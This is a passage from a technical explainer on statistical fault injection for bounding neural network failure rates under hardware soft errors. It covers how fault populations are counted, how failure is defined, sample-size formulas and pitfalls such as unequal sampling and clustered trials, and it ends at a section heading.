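# Statistical fault injection for bounding neural network failure rates under hardware soft errors

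## Soft errors, fault populations and what counts as a failure

Statistical fault injection (SFI) estimates how often a hardware error makes a computing system fail. An engineer corrupts a random sample of the bits in a running system, one bit per run, and counts how many of the corruptions spoil the output. The engineer then uses that count to compute an interval that should contain the failure rate for all the bits, tested or not. The method developed in integrated circuit testing, where researchers already routinely injected random samples of errors but, according to *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), never quantified the confidence in their results. Engineers now apply the method to neural networks, which help steer vehicles and read medical scans, and have far more bits than most teams can test one by one.

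A soft error is a transient corruption of stored or computed data that leaves the hardware undamaged, so writing back the correct value restores normal operation. In a neural network, a flipped bit may have no noticeable effect, or it may ruin every output until someone reloads the network. The failure rate, p, is the share of possible faults that cause a failure, given that one fault has occurred. It does not measure how often faults occur.

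### How a bit flips

A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. A charged particle passing through the silicon frees electrons along its path, and if the cell collects enough of them, the bit flips. Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* lists three main sources of such upsets: radioactive contaminants, cosmic rays, and the reaction of cosmic-ray neutrons with boron-10, an isotope that some older chips contained in their insulating layers. Radioactive contamination was the first source identified. An Intel memory chip introduced in 1974 began to fail at random in the late 1970s, and in 1978 May and Woods of Intel traced the failures to alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in the package's ceramic lid. Most of the cosmic-ray particles that cause upsets at ground level are neutrons, which carry no charge and upset a circuit only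 by striking an atomic nucleus and releasing charged fragments.

A radiation strike can have no observable effect, briefly disturb the circuit, change a logic state, or cause permanent damage (Chatterjee, 2020, *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*). Soft errors are the middle two outcomes. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks on small low-power devices, also attributes soft errors to voltage fluctuations, electromagnetic disturbance, and timing violations on chips that run at reduced voltage to save energy, and notes that heat and ageing make all of these more likely.

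Unlike a soft error, a stuck-at fault is permanent, so the cell always reads 0 or always reads 1, whatever is written to it. Several of the basic SFI results for neural networks nonetheless come from stuck-at faults. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, justify this choice on the grounds that such faults are frequent in ageing memories and that permanent faults hurt accuracy more than temporary ones in earlier work. The distinction matters less for stored weights, because a network never rewrites them while in use, and a soft error in a weight therefore also persists until something reloads the correct value. The results for stuck-at faults carry over fairly well to soft errors, provided that one counts the faults correctly.

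### Where a flip can land

A network processes an image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (the numbers learned in training) and adds up the products. The results, called activations, become the next layer's inputs. Unlike the weights, activations differ from image to image.

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical layout of a DNN accelerator. Data moves from external memory into a large shared buffer and then to an array of processing engines, each with a multiplier, an adder and often some small buffers of its own. A flip can therefore hit a weight or an activation in storage, or it can hit the arithmetic logic, where latches hold values between steps. Li and colleagues treat faults in the logic separately from faults in the buffers because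 they spread differently. The hardware reads a corrupted value in a latch once, but it may read one in a buffer many times, because buffers store data for reuse, and a single flip then contaminates many sums within a short time.

The same study found many cases in which one soft error changed the classification of a truck. In its example, a self-driving car's network labels an oncoming truck a bird, so the car may not brake in time. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC), meaning a wrong output with no program crash or error signal.

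### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a running system and recording what happens to its output. To inject faults into weights, the experimenter first runs the intact network on a fixed set of inputs and saves the outputs. This fault-free reference run is called the "golden run". The experimenter then inverts one bit of one weight, runs the same inputs again, compares the two sets of outputs, and restores the bit before the next trial.

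How closely an injected fault resembles a real particle strike depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) compare three methods in *TreeFI*. Putting the actual chip in a radiation beam is the most realistic, but it needs a special facility and is awkward to repeat. Simulating the circuit captures much of the hardware detail, but it takes a lot of computation and needs a low-level model of the chip that outsiders may not have. Software injection, which edits numbers in the running program, is the least accurate but by far the most convenient, and it works before any chip exists. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flips bits in the instructions that a graphics processor executes, a method that falls between circuit simulation and software injection in detail and speed.

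The main SFI studies of neural networks inject faults in software, so their failure rates are conditional on an error having already reached a weight or an activation. These rates exclude strikes that the circuit masks before that point and strikes on control circuitry that has no counterpart among the program's values.

These studies also make the single-fault assumption, which is that each run contains exactly one corrupted bit. Bires and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt it for convenience. They aim to sample a well-defined set of faults efficiently and leave the realism of the fault model to others, noting that real faults may hit several bits or come in correlated groups. The assumption keeps the set of possible faults much smaller, since a network with 8.6 million bits has 8.6 million single flips, few enough to list, but about 37 trillion pairs of flips.

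### Counting the fault population

The fault population, N, is the set of all possible faults under a chosen fault model. Every failure rate is the fraction of faults in such a set that cause a failure, so the set must be defined exactly.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, worked with ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 268,346 weights. Each weight is a 32-bit floating-point number (one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits). The number of single-bit flips is

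268,346 × 32 = 8,587,072.

The team injected stuck-at faults, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which doubles the list:

8,587,072 × 2 = 17,174,144.

Half of those faults do nothing. Because the weights stay fixed, each bit has one stuck-at fault that matches its current value and changes nothing, and one that has the same effect as a flip. The failure rate across all stuck-at faults is therefore half the rate for single-bit flips. When Ruospo and colleagues injected all 17,174,144 stuck-at faults into ResNet-20, 1.16% caused failures. For MobileNetV2, a larger classifier with 2,203,584 weights and 141,029,376 stuck-at faults, the figure was 1.11%. As shares of single-bit flips, these are about 2.3% and 2.2%. Comparing the published 1.16% directly with a figure from a soft-error study would make ResNet-20 seem twice as robust as it is.

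It is also easy to confuse counting weights with counting bits. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) studied ViT-Tiny, a compact vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The model has 5,526,346 weights of 32 bits each, or 176,843,072 bits in total. The paper describes its 16,538 injections as 0.30% of the fault population, which is correct if the population is the weights, but the sample is only about 0.009% of the bits that could flip. The choice between weights and bits changes what the percentage means but makes almost no difference to the precision of the estimate, for reasons that belong to the sampling mathematics.

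The measured failure rate also depends on how likely the experimenter is to draw each fault. Bhaduri and colleagues say they first pick one of the network's parameter tensors (its separate arrays of weights) with equal probability, then a weight inside it, then a bit. In ViT-Tiny, the scale parameters of the last normalisation layer form a tensor of 192 numbers, while the largest weight matrix in each block has 147,456. A given bit in the small tensor is therefore 768 times as likely to be drawn as a given bit in the large one, whereas a particle is equally likely to hit either. The resulting failure rate is an average over tensors, and it equals the average over bits only if small and large tensors are about equally fragile.

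Activations make the list of possible faults longer because their values depend on the input image, so an activation fault is defined by an input as well as a location and a bit. Bires and colleagues give activation populations from 9,437,184 faults for ResNet8, a very small classifier, to 232,390,656 for the transformer DeiT-Base. These totals appear to cover a single image, since the ResNet8 figure is 294,912 activation values times 32 bits. The exhaustive ResNet8 campaign used 5,000 images, so its population is about 47 billion if each combination of image, location and bit counts as a separate fault.

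A stuck-at fault is always present, but a soft error occurs at a particular moment. The same flip in the same buffer may cause a failure if it occurs just before the hardware reads the value and be harmless if it occurs just after. Ruospo and colleagues point out that for transient faults N must therefore also include every instant at which the fault could occur. Their 2025 paper cites a study of a server processor in which the population for one run of an application was 150 trillion flips. Software studies of weights mostly avoid this problem by flipping the bit before inference starts and leaving it flipped for the whole test set. This is a sensible model for a weight stored in memory, but it suits a buffer much less well because the next piece of data may overwrite the error almost at once.

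### The cost of testing every fault

An exhaustive campaign injects every fault in the population. For small networks it is possible, and the few that exist are valuable because they give the true failure rate against which one can check a sampled estimate. The ResNet-20 campaign took about 37 days on one desktop graphics card, with 10,000 test images for each fault, or roughly 0.19 seconds a fault. MobileNetV2 took about 54 days. (That works out at only 0.03 seconds a fault for the larger of the two networks, so the campaigns presumably did not run in quite the same way.)

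ViT-Tiny is only about two and a half times the size of MobileNetV2, yet Bhaduri and colleagues put an exhaustive campaign for it out of reach. Each of their tests took about ten seconds:

176,843,072 × 10 s ≈ 1.77 billion seconds ≈ 56 years.

The test setup accounts for some of those years. Each ten-second test ran 1,000 images on a desktop processor with no graphics card, in a program that reloaded the entire network after every trial. At the 0.19 seconds per test of the ResNet-20 campaign, ViT-Tiny would need about a year, which is long but conceivable. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical as networks grow. The team later cut the time per test to 1.9 seconds on ViT-Small, partly by restoring only the corrupted tensor and presumably also because it used 128 images instead of 1,000. ViT-Small has 694,533,248 bits, so an exhaustive campaign would still take about 42 years. ViT-Base, a standard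 size with some 86 million weights, would take close to nine centuries at ten seconds per test. Ruospo and colleagues mention Google's Switch Transformer, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Stored at 32 bits each, those parameters allow about 51 trillion bit flips, which would take some 1,600 years to test at a thousandth of a second each.

Retraining makes matters worse. It changes the weights, and an exhaustive campaign describes only the weights it tested.

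### What counts as a failure

SFI must classify every injected fault as a failure or not, and researchers define failure differently. Bires and colleagues count a failure when the network's top prediction for an image differs from that of the reference run. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective on the 2017 study, call this SDC-1 and define three other categories. SDC-5 means that the faulty run's top prediction is not among the reference run's top five, and SDC-10% and SDC-20% mean that the confidence score of the top prediction has changed by more than 10% or 20%. Bhaduri and colleagues measure accuracy over a set of images and count a failure when it falls by more than a tolerance, or when the corrupted weight produces non-finite values (infinities or the "not a number" code that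 results from undefined arithmetic). A crash is a separate kind of failure. It is disruptive but visible rather than silent, so a supervising program can restart the system.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a network classifies 100 test images into ten classes and gets 92 right without faults. An engineer injects ten bit flips, one at a time.

| Flip | Top predictions changed | Images right (92 without a fault) | What happened |
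| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 92 | Nothing |
| 5 | 1 | 92 | One wrong answer became a different wrong answer |
| 6 | 4 | 90 | Slight damage |
| 7 | 15 | 80 | Clear damage |
| 8 | 90 | 10 | Same answer for every image |
| 9 | 91 | 10 | Non-finite values throughout |
| 10 | no output | no output | Program crashed |

For the same network and injections, the failure rate depends on how failures are counted. If a failure is any changed top prediction, flips 5 to 9 fail and the rate is 50%. If it is a loss of more than five points of accuracy, only flips 7, 8 and 9 fail and the rate is 30%. Counting only non-finite values gives 10%, as does counting only crashes, though for a different flip. The rate can also be calculated over pairs of flip and image instead of flips. The ten flips and 100 images make 1,000 pairs, of which 201 show a changed prediction, for a rate of 20.1%.

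The failure rate measured in a fault injection campaign depends on what counts as a failure. Bhaduri and colleagues sorted their 16,538 ViT-Tiny injections by severity: 98 produced non-finite values, 352 pushed accuracy below 20%, 15 left it between 20% and 50%, 20 caused a smaller but significant drop, 234 a minor one, and 15,819 no drop at all. They count all but the last two groups as failures, which gives a rate of 2.93%. Counting only non-finite values would give 0.59%, adding the collapses below 20% would give 2.72%, and also counting all smaller losses of accuracy would give 4.35%. The 2.72% and 2.93% figures are close because ViT-Tiny tends either to survive a flip or to collapse, so the threshold can move a long way without reclassifying many faults. The rate changes more if the definition leaves out the collapses or includes minor drops. Non-finite values take little computation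 to detect, and an operator who caught them all and reran the affected computation would reduce the 2.93% to 2.34%.

In other settings, the definition of failure hardly matters. Li and colleagues found little difference between their four grades of failure in networks trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. When an error displaced the top answer, the new one mostly came from outside the original top five, with a confidence that differed from the original answer's by more than 20%.

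What counts as a failure also depends on the size of the test set. The team judged each flip in ViT-Small on 128 images, so one image accounts for almost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and an effect on a smaller share of images is likely to go unseen. Minor accuracy drops made up 1.41% of the injections on ViT-Tiny, which was tested on 1,000 images, but only about 0.09% of those on ViT-Small. The networks and datasets also differ, but the smaller test set is probably much of the reason. The authors justify using 128 images by arguing that most failures are collapses that any 128 images would reveal. That argument is reasonable for the failure rate as they define it, but would not be for a stricter definition.

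What counts as a failure also depends on whether one compares the faulty output with the reference run or with the correct answer. ResNet-20 misclassifies 8.3% of its test images with no fault present, so a comparison with the correct answers has to subtract those errors. A comparison with the reference run isolates the effect of the flip. A change in accuracy can also hide some of that effect, because mistakes that the flip corrects cancel out mistakes that it introduces.

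Failure is even harder to judge for language models. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, drift in meaning and abrupt breakdowns of generation among the possible effects, and there is no single top answer to check for these. A reply that differs from the reference reply may be just as good. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which injects faults across several models, tasks and stages of inference, adds that language models are not deterministic. If two fault-free runs can produce different outputs, comparison with one reference run can't show which differences the fault caused.

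All this makes published failure rates hard to compare. The 2025 retrospective collects estimates from several studies of image networks, and those given as numbers range from 0.09% to 1.6%. The retrospective acknowledges that the studies did not all use the same fault model or number format. Its table therefore supports the broad conclusion that most flips never reach the output, but can't be used to rank one network above another.

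### Sweeps over error rates

Many reliability studies of neural networks inject faults at a chosen error rate rather than one at a time. They flip bits at random throughout the network, measure the accuracy, repeat the trial, and plot the average accuracy as the rate rises. Debnath and colleagues give each weight or activation the same independent chance of corruption and flip one bit in each one selected. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* also injects many flips at once, at a set bit error rate, to mimic errors in an accelerator's on-chip memory.

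Such a sweep does not measure p. Corrupting each weight in ResNet-20 with a probability of one in 10,000 produces an average of about 27 flips per trial. If 2.3% of flips are harmful on their own, and flips do not interact, about 47% of trials contain at least one harmful flip. Under the simplifying assumption that every harmful flip reduces the network to guessing among its ten classes, at 10% accuracy, and that the other flips do nothing, the average accuracy over many trials would be about 53%, though no single trial would come near that value. A reader of the plot would see a network degrading gradually, when in each trial it had either worked or collapsed.

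Bhaduri and colleagues object that sweeps, usually run with a fixed number of repetitions, give no statistical confidence about the chance that one random flip causes a failure. That is correct, but a researcher can still put a confidence interval around a different quantity, the average accuracy at a given error rate. Sweeps also capture flips that are harmless alone but damaging together, which single-fault campaigns exclude by design. A sweep is therefore the more natural experiment for a memory running at such a low voltage that many cells fail at once. Neither sweeps nor SFI can bound the harm from flips that an attacker chooses, because both average over random flips.

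## How a random sample gives a confidence interval

Once the network, the test images and the definition of failure are fixed, injecting a given fault either always causes a failure or never does. Let K be the number of faults that cause a failure, out of the N in the population, so that p = K/N. Finding K exactly would require injecting all N faults.

The experimenter instead draws n different faults at random, giving every fault the same chance of selection, and injects them one at a time. If X of them cause failures, the estimate of p is p̂ = X/n. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different X, so calculating an interval around p̂ requires knowing how much p̂ typically differs from p.

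### From the count to the interval

When the experimenter draws without replacement, X follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = x) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the samples that contain exactly x harmful faults, and the denominator counts all possible samples of size n. The average value of X is np, and its variance (the mean squared distance from that average) is

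np(1 − p) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

This is exact, but for a sizeable network it requires numbers with tens of thousands of digits, so in practice two approximations replace it.

The first is the binomial distribution, which treats the draws as independent, as if the experimenter put each fault back on the list before drawing the next. When the list is long, the draws are nearly independent even without replacement. ResNet-20, for example, has 17,174,144 stuck-at faults, of which about 199,000 are harmful, and removing one harmful fault lowers the chance that the next draw is harmful by less than one ten-millionth. According to the textbook chapter *8.1 Inference for a Single Proportion*, the binomial is acceptable when the population is at least 20 times as large as the sample. Under the binomial, the variance of X simplifies to np(1 − p).

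The second approximation replaces the binomial distribution with the normal distribution, or bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies for a large number of independent draws. According to course notes from Portland Community College, the sample should contain at least ten successes and ten failures. A sample of 16,625 faults from ResNet-20 would contain about 193 harmful ones, well above that minimum. The outcomes of individual faults don't need to be normally distributed, and they can't be, because each fault has only two possible outcomes. Ruospo and colleagues make this point in criticizing the 2009 paper that introduced the method, which they say assumed a normally distributed population.

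A normal variable lies within t standard deviations of its mean with a known probability: 95% for t = 1.96, 99% for t = 2.58 and 99.9% for t = 3.29. (In their 2025 paper, Ruospo and colleagues list 3.09 for 99.9%. That value leaves a tenth of a per cent in each tail, so it corresponds to 99.8%, and a campaign planned with it would inject about 12% too few faults.) Dividing the count by n turns its standard deviation into that of p̂, and the margin of error is

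e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The confidence interval runs from p̂ − e to p̂ + e. A 99% confidence level means that if many random samples were drawn and an interval computed from each, about 99 in 100 of the intervals would contain p.

The binomial step dropped the factor (N − n)/(N − 1), and restoring it gives the finite population correction:

e = t × √( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The factor equals 1 for a sample of one fault and falls to 0 when n = N, because a campaign that injects every possible fault has no sampling error.

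### Solving for the sample size

An engineer planning a campaign usually picks e and the confidence level first and wants to know n. Squaring both sides and multiplying by n(N − 1) gives

e² × n × (N − 1) = t² × p(1 − p) × (N − n).

Collecting the terms in n and dividing gives the sample-size formula:

n = N / ( 1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² × p(1 − p)) )

The derivation in the 2023 paper by Ruospo and colleagues may confuse readers because it uses the variance of the whole count, np(1 − p), where it should use the variance of a single draw, p(1 − p). If that substitution were carried through, n would cancel out. The paper's final formula is still correct.

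The formula requires a value for p, the quantity the campaign is meant to estimate. The usual solution is to set p = 0.5. Since p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the product reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, and any other value would require a smaller sample. This worst-case choice implies nothing about how fragile the network is.

For ResNet-20 at a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, e = 0.01, t = 2.58 and N = 17,174,144. Then t² × p(1 − p) = 6.6564 × 0.25 = 1.6641, and e²(N − 1) = 1,717.4, so

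n = 17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.4/1.6641) = 17,174,144 / 1,033.04 ≈ 16,625.

At the speed of the exhaustive ResNet-20 campaign, these tests would take about 52 minutes instead of 37 days.

Under the worst-case assumption of p = 0.5, the formula gives a sample of 16,625 injections. If the experimenter had known that the true rate was 1.16%, it would have given only about 763. But that smaller sample would contain about nine harmful faults, slightly too few for the rule of ten, so the larger sample also protects the normal approximation. After the campaign, the experimenter can replace 0.5 with p̂ in the margin formula. With 16,625 injections and an estimate near 1.16%, the margin shrinks from 1 percentage point to about 0.21.

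### Why a larger network hardly needs a larger sample

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N shows where the population size enters. Write n₀ for t² × p(1 − p)/e², the sample that an infinite population would need. Then

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N).

For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, n₀ is 16,641. Once N is in the millions, the fraction (n₀ − 1)/N is tiny and n is almost equal to n₀. A network with a trillion 32-bit weights has 32 trillion possible bit flips and needs a sample of 16,641, which is 16 more than for ResNet-20. Each random draw gives about the same information about p whether the list has millions of entries or trillions.

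The margin has a much larger effect, because e is squared. These are the sample sizes at 99% confidence with p = 0.5:

| Fault population | N | Margin 1 point | Margin 0.1 point | Margin 0.01 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short list | 50,000 | 12,486 | 48,542 | 49,985 |
| ResNet-20, stuck-at faults | 17,174,144 | 16,625 | 1,517,100 | 15.6 million |
| MobileNetV2, stuck-at faults | 141,029,376 | 16,639 | 1,644,693 | 76.3 million |
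| A trillion 32-bit weights, flips | 32 trillion | 16,641 | 1,664,100 | 166 million |

For the trillion-weight network, each tenfold cut in the margin multiplies the required sample size by 100. For ResNet-20, the first cut multiplies it by 91, but the second multiplies it by only about 10 because the sample then includes nine-tenths of the population and the finite population correction limits its growth. Ruospo and colleagues use the list of 50,000 faults to show that sampling by the formula can save almost no work, since a margin of 0.1 percentage point requires testing 97% of the faults.

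By the same arithmetic, counting bits instead of weights barely changes the required sample size. Bhaduri and colleagues ran 16,538 injections on ViT-Tiny, the number the formula gives for the model's 5,526,346 weights with t taken to more decimal places (2.5758). Using its 176,843,072 bits instead would have added 48 injections. Without those extra injections, the worst-case margin for the bits is 1.001 percentage points instead of 1.

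### Where the formula came from

Leveugle, Calvez, Maistri and Vanhauwaert brought this formula into fault injection in their 2009 paper *Statistical Fault Injection*. They treated the possible faults in a circuit as a finite population, assumed uniform sampling without replacement, and recommended p = 0.5. In their worked example of 4,063,170 possible faults, a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires 385 injections, less than 0.01% of the population. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to 663. Narrowing the margin at 95% confidence increases it much more, to 9,581 injections for one percentage point and 776,792, almost a fifth of the population, for a tenth of a point.

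The experiments in *Statistical Fault Injection* used a coprocessor for the Advanced Encryption Standard, according to Ruospo and colleagues. The paper's abstract reports that the results fully support the approach. Among the earlier sampling proposals in the 2023 survey by Ruospo and colleagues, this is the only one whose originators checked it against exhaustive results.

The mathematics was already known in the field. In 1991 Daehn published a probability model for circuit testing that gives the chance of finding r detected faults in a random sample of R, without an exhaustive comparison. Powell, Arlat and colleagues applied sampling theory to fault-tolerant computers in the 1990s. They estimated coverage, the probability that a system recovers from a fault. Coverage equals 1 − p if a failure is defined as not recovering. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, by Cukier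 and Arlat, describes that earlier work, which included estimators for simple random samples and for samples drawn separately from parts of the population, with confidence limits from the normal approximation. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, by Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), added Bayesian limits. The claim in the 2009 abstract that published articles never quantified the confidence in their samples was therefore too strong. However, the 2009 paper gave engineers a simple rule for choosing a sample size before starting, and neural network researchers adopted it.

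### Whether faults must be equally dangerous

Ruospo and colleagues argue that many applications of the formula to neural networks break one of its assumptions. The binomial distribution describes Bernoulli trials, which are independent trials with two outcomes and the same chance of success each time. Here, a "success" is an injected fault that causes a failure. Faults in a network vary widely in how dangerous they are, since their effects depend on the layer, the bit position and many other factors. Ruospo and colleagues use an example from a statistics textbook, in which officers at a checkpoint record whether drivers are wearing seat belts. They argue that the checks are not Bernoulli trials if drivers under 20 have a different chance of going without a seat belt from drivers in their fifties. They conclude that the formula can't identify the most critical layers or bits, but they accept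 its use for the overall failure rate of a network treated as a black box.

Faults can differ in how likely they are to be harmful without breaking the assumption, because p is the chance that a random draw turns up a harmful fault. Suppose that a tenth of drivers are young and 32% of them wear no seat belt, compared with 2% of everyone else, so that 5% of all drivers are unbelted. If an officer stops cars at random, without regard to age, each stop is a Bernoulli trial with a 5% chance of finding an unbelted driver, even though neither age group has a 5% rate.

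Course notes from the University of Waterloo give a short proof that the estimate p̂ is unbiased for any sample with equal selection probabilities. Let V be 1 if a draw turns up a harmful fault and 0 if it does not. Every fault is equally likely to be drawn, so the average value of V is K/N, which is p. The estimate p̂ is the mean of n such values, so its average is also p. This holds for sampling without replacement too, because each draw, considered by itself, is still equally likely to be any fault on the list.

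For the same reason, the width of the interval does not depend on where the harmful faults are. The hypergeometric distribution depends only on N, K and n, so it is the same whether the K harmful faults are all in one layer or scattered across the network. The method also works when a fault's outcome varies. If a language model's output changes from run to run, a given fault may cause a failure only some of the time. The chance that a randomly drawn fault causes a failure in a single run is then the average failure probability over all faults.

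As a remedy, Ruospo and colleagues divide the population by layer and bit position and assume that all faults in one group share the same p. But Bires and colleagues injected 65,536 flips of a single bit position into one layer of activations in ResNet8 and found that accuracy dropped sharply for some stored values and hardly at all for others. If the formula required equally dangerous faults, as Ruospo and colleagues claim, these smaller groups would not meet that condition either. The formula requires every unit to have the same probability of being selected, which Ruospo and colleagues state in their 2025 paper, although they later repeat the Bernoulli objection in the same paper.

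An experiment on a very different kind of network supports this. Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks on SRAM FPGAs*, studied a handwritten-digit classifier with one-bit weights and activations, running on a programmable chip. The circuit had 6,462 flip-flops (one-bit storage elements), and one classification took 235 clock cycles. The team simulated a flip in every flip-flop at every cycle, 1,518,570 faults in all, and compared the results with those from samples sized for three margins of error at 99% confidence.

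| Share of faults (%) | Exhaustive | Margin 0.3 | Margin 1 | Margin 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole circuit: output altered, classification still right | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.84 | 1.51 |
| Whole circuit: crash | 2.25 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 1.66 |
| Whole circuit: wrong classification | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| First layer: output altered, classification still right | 8.54 | 8.52 | 8.43 | 4.97 |
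| Fourth layer: crash | 3.06 | 3.00 | 3.36 | 5.17 |

The effects of faults differ greatly between layers of this circuit. Flips that altered the output but left the classification right made up 8.54% of faults in the first layer and 0.01% in the last. Yet all nine estimates for the whole circuit fall well within their stated margins. Estimates for single layers can be much less accurate. With the five-point margin, the estimate of the first layer's rate is little more than half the true value, and the estimate of the fourth layer's crash rate is more than two-thirds too high. The fourth layer's estimate of 5.17% corresponds to about six crashes in 116 injections.

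These errors for single layers support the objection in one respect, which is that a sample sized for the whole network contains few faults from any one part of it. When the 16,625 injections fall at random across ResNet-20, only about 27 land in the first layer, and the worst-case margin for that layer is about 25 points. Each of the largest layers gets about 2,284 injections, for a margin of 2.7 points. Each of the 32 bit positions gets about 520, for a margin of 5.7 points, and one bit position within the first layer gets less than one injection on average. Ruospo and colleagues rightly complain that researchers have drawn conclusions about bits from samples sized for whole networks without noticing how the margin changes. This problem comes from the sample size, however. The formula set the one-point margin only for the network as a whole, yet the 2023 paper judges overall sampling invalid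 because its error, averaged over layers, exceeded one point.

Souvatzoglou and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a one-point margin can be trusted, but not a five-point one. They had already reached the same conclusion for the chip's configuration memory, which sets how the circuit is wired, by comparing about 16,000 injections with 194,000. The rule worked for them because the circuit has only five parts of fairly similar size, and each received thousands of injections. It would not work for a network with fifty layers, some of them tiny.

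### Unequal chances of selection

Drawing faults with unequal probabilities breaks the guarantee. If the experimenter draws fault i with probability qᵢ, the plain average of the results estimates a failure rate that weights fault i by qᵢ. This rate differs from p whenever the faults more likely to be drawn are more or less dangerous than the rest. Multiplying each result by 1/(N × qᵢ) before averaging makes the estimate unbiased again. A fault drawn with twice the uniform probability 1/N then counts half as much.

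Picking a tensor first and then a weight inside it, as Bhaduri and colleagues did with ViT-Tiny, is an uneven draw of this kind, and it can put the estimate far from the true rate. Suppose a network has two tensors, one with 99% of the bits and a failure rate of 1%, the other with 1% of the bits and a failure rate of 10%. The true overall rate is 1.09%. An experimenter who draws 8,000 faults from each tensor and pools the results will get an estimate near 5.5%, with a 99% margin of about half a point. Drawing more faults would narrow that interval without moving it toward the true rate. Weighting each tensor's failure rate by its share of the bits gives an estimate of about 1.09%, give or take 0.28 points. But since half of the injections went to a tensor with only 1% of the bits, the worst-case precision is that of a uniform sample of about 8,160 faults instead of 16,000. Reweighted results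 therefore need their own margin calculation, because the standard formula would understate the margin.

The same mistake has distorted studies of ordinary software. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, trace it to a common shortcut. A value in memory stays unchanged between the instruction that writes it and the next one that reads it, so flipping a given bit has the same effect at any moment in that interval. Experimenters therefore test one flip of each bit per interval and skip flips that a later write would erase. In the paper's small example, 12 clock cycles and nine memory bits make 108 possible faults, of which only eight need testing, each standing for seven equivalent faults. If four of the eight cause failures, the failure rate is 4 × 7 / 108, or 25.9%, rather than the 50% found by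 counting only the tested faults.

The effect was then measured on two test programs from an embedded operating system, each in a plain version and a version hardened against memory errors. The complete reduced list of tests was run, so there was no sampling error, but the unweighted results were wrong by 9.1 to 33.2 percentage points. For one hardened program, the unweighted failure rate was 20.4% and the weighted one about 0.01%. Data that stays in memory for a long time is more likely to be hit by radiation than data that the program reads right away, and the unweighted count ignores that difference.

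When experimenters combine this shortcut with sampling, Schirmeier and colleagues recommend drawing from the full list. If several draws land in the same interval, one test is enough, but its result must count once for each draw.

Reweighting can also explain why two neural network studies disagree. Bires and colleagues group the values in a layer into ranges, measure the failure rate in each range, and weight each rate by how often values in that range occur. On the transformer DeiT-Tiny, their estimates for individual layers differed from those of the method that Ruospo and colleagues proposed in 2023. The two sets of estimates matched when Bires and colleagues applied their weights to the older method's raw results, so the older method's injections were usable and the difference came from how the results were combined.

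### Many images under one fault

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Running more images through a network with the same corrupted weight takes little extra effort, but those runs are not independent, and it is easy to count them as separate trials by mistake. Ruospo and colleagues correctly counted each fault as one trial in their exhaustive campaigns. Counting each pair of fault and image would have inflated the number of trials by a factor of 10,000, because they used 10,000 test images.

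The pairs are not independent, because one flip tends to change the prediction for most images or for none. In a hypothetical campaign, 1,000 random flips are each tested on 10,000 images. Twenty of the flips change the prediction for 90% of the images, and the rest change nothing, so predictions change in 1.8% of the ten million pairs. Treating the pairs as independent trials gives a 99% margin of 0.011 points. But all the changes came from 20 flips, and another sample of 1,000 might easily have contained 14 such flips or 27. The correct method is to calculate the share of changed images for each flip, then divide the standard deviation of those 1,000 shares by the square root of 1,000 to get the standard error. The resulting 99% margin is 1.03 points, about 95 times as wide. The ten million pairs therefore estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 1,100 independent pairs would.

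Statisticians call such data clustered. The simplest way to handle clustering is to record one result per fault, such as whether accuracy fell by more than a set amount, and to let n be the number of faults. Extra images then make each result more reliable but don't increase the sample size. The problem is smaller for activation faults, because each activation value belongs to one image. Bires and colleagues choose a new location for each image when they inject activation faults, but run each corrupted weight on all the images under consideration.

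The test images add sampling error if the failure rate is meant to describe the inputs the network will receive in use, because they are only a sample of those inputs. Every fault is tested on the same images, so injecting more faults can't reduce this error, and the sample-size formula doesn't account for it. This error doesn't arise when the failure rate is meant to describe only the test set, since the images are then fixed.

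Repeating a campaign can expose a broken assumption even when its source is unclear. *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (2017) describes ten sets of single-bit injections into supercomputer programs, with 1,000 to 10,000 tests per set. For the program CG, the share of runs that succeeded despite the fault was 62% in the set of 1,000 tests and 78% in the set of 6,000. For MG, it was 81% with 1,000 tests and 91% with 3,000. The paper attributes the differences to limits of the statistical approach, including the limited confidence level and the need to guess the program's resilience in advance. Neither can account for gaps of this size. If both CG sets were uniform, independent samples from the same population, a gap of more than about four points would occur less than 1% of the time. The observed gap is 16 points, or about ten standard errors. More likely, the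 sets did not sample the same faults in the same way, or the tests within a set were not independent.

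## Bounds when failures are rare or none is seen

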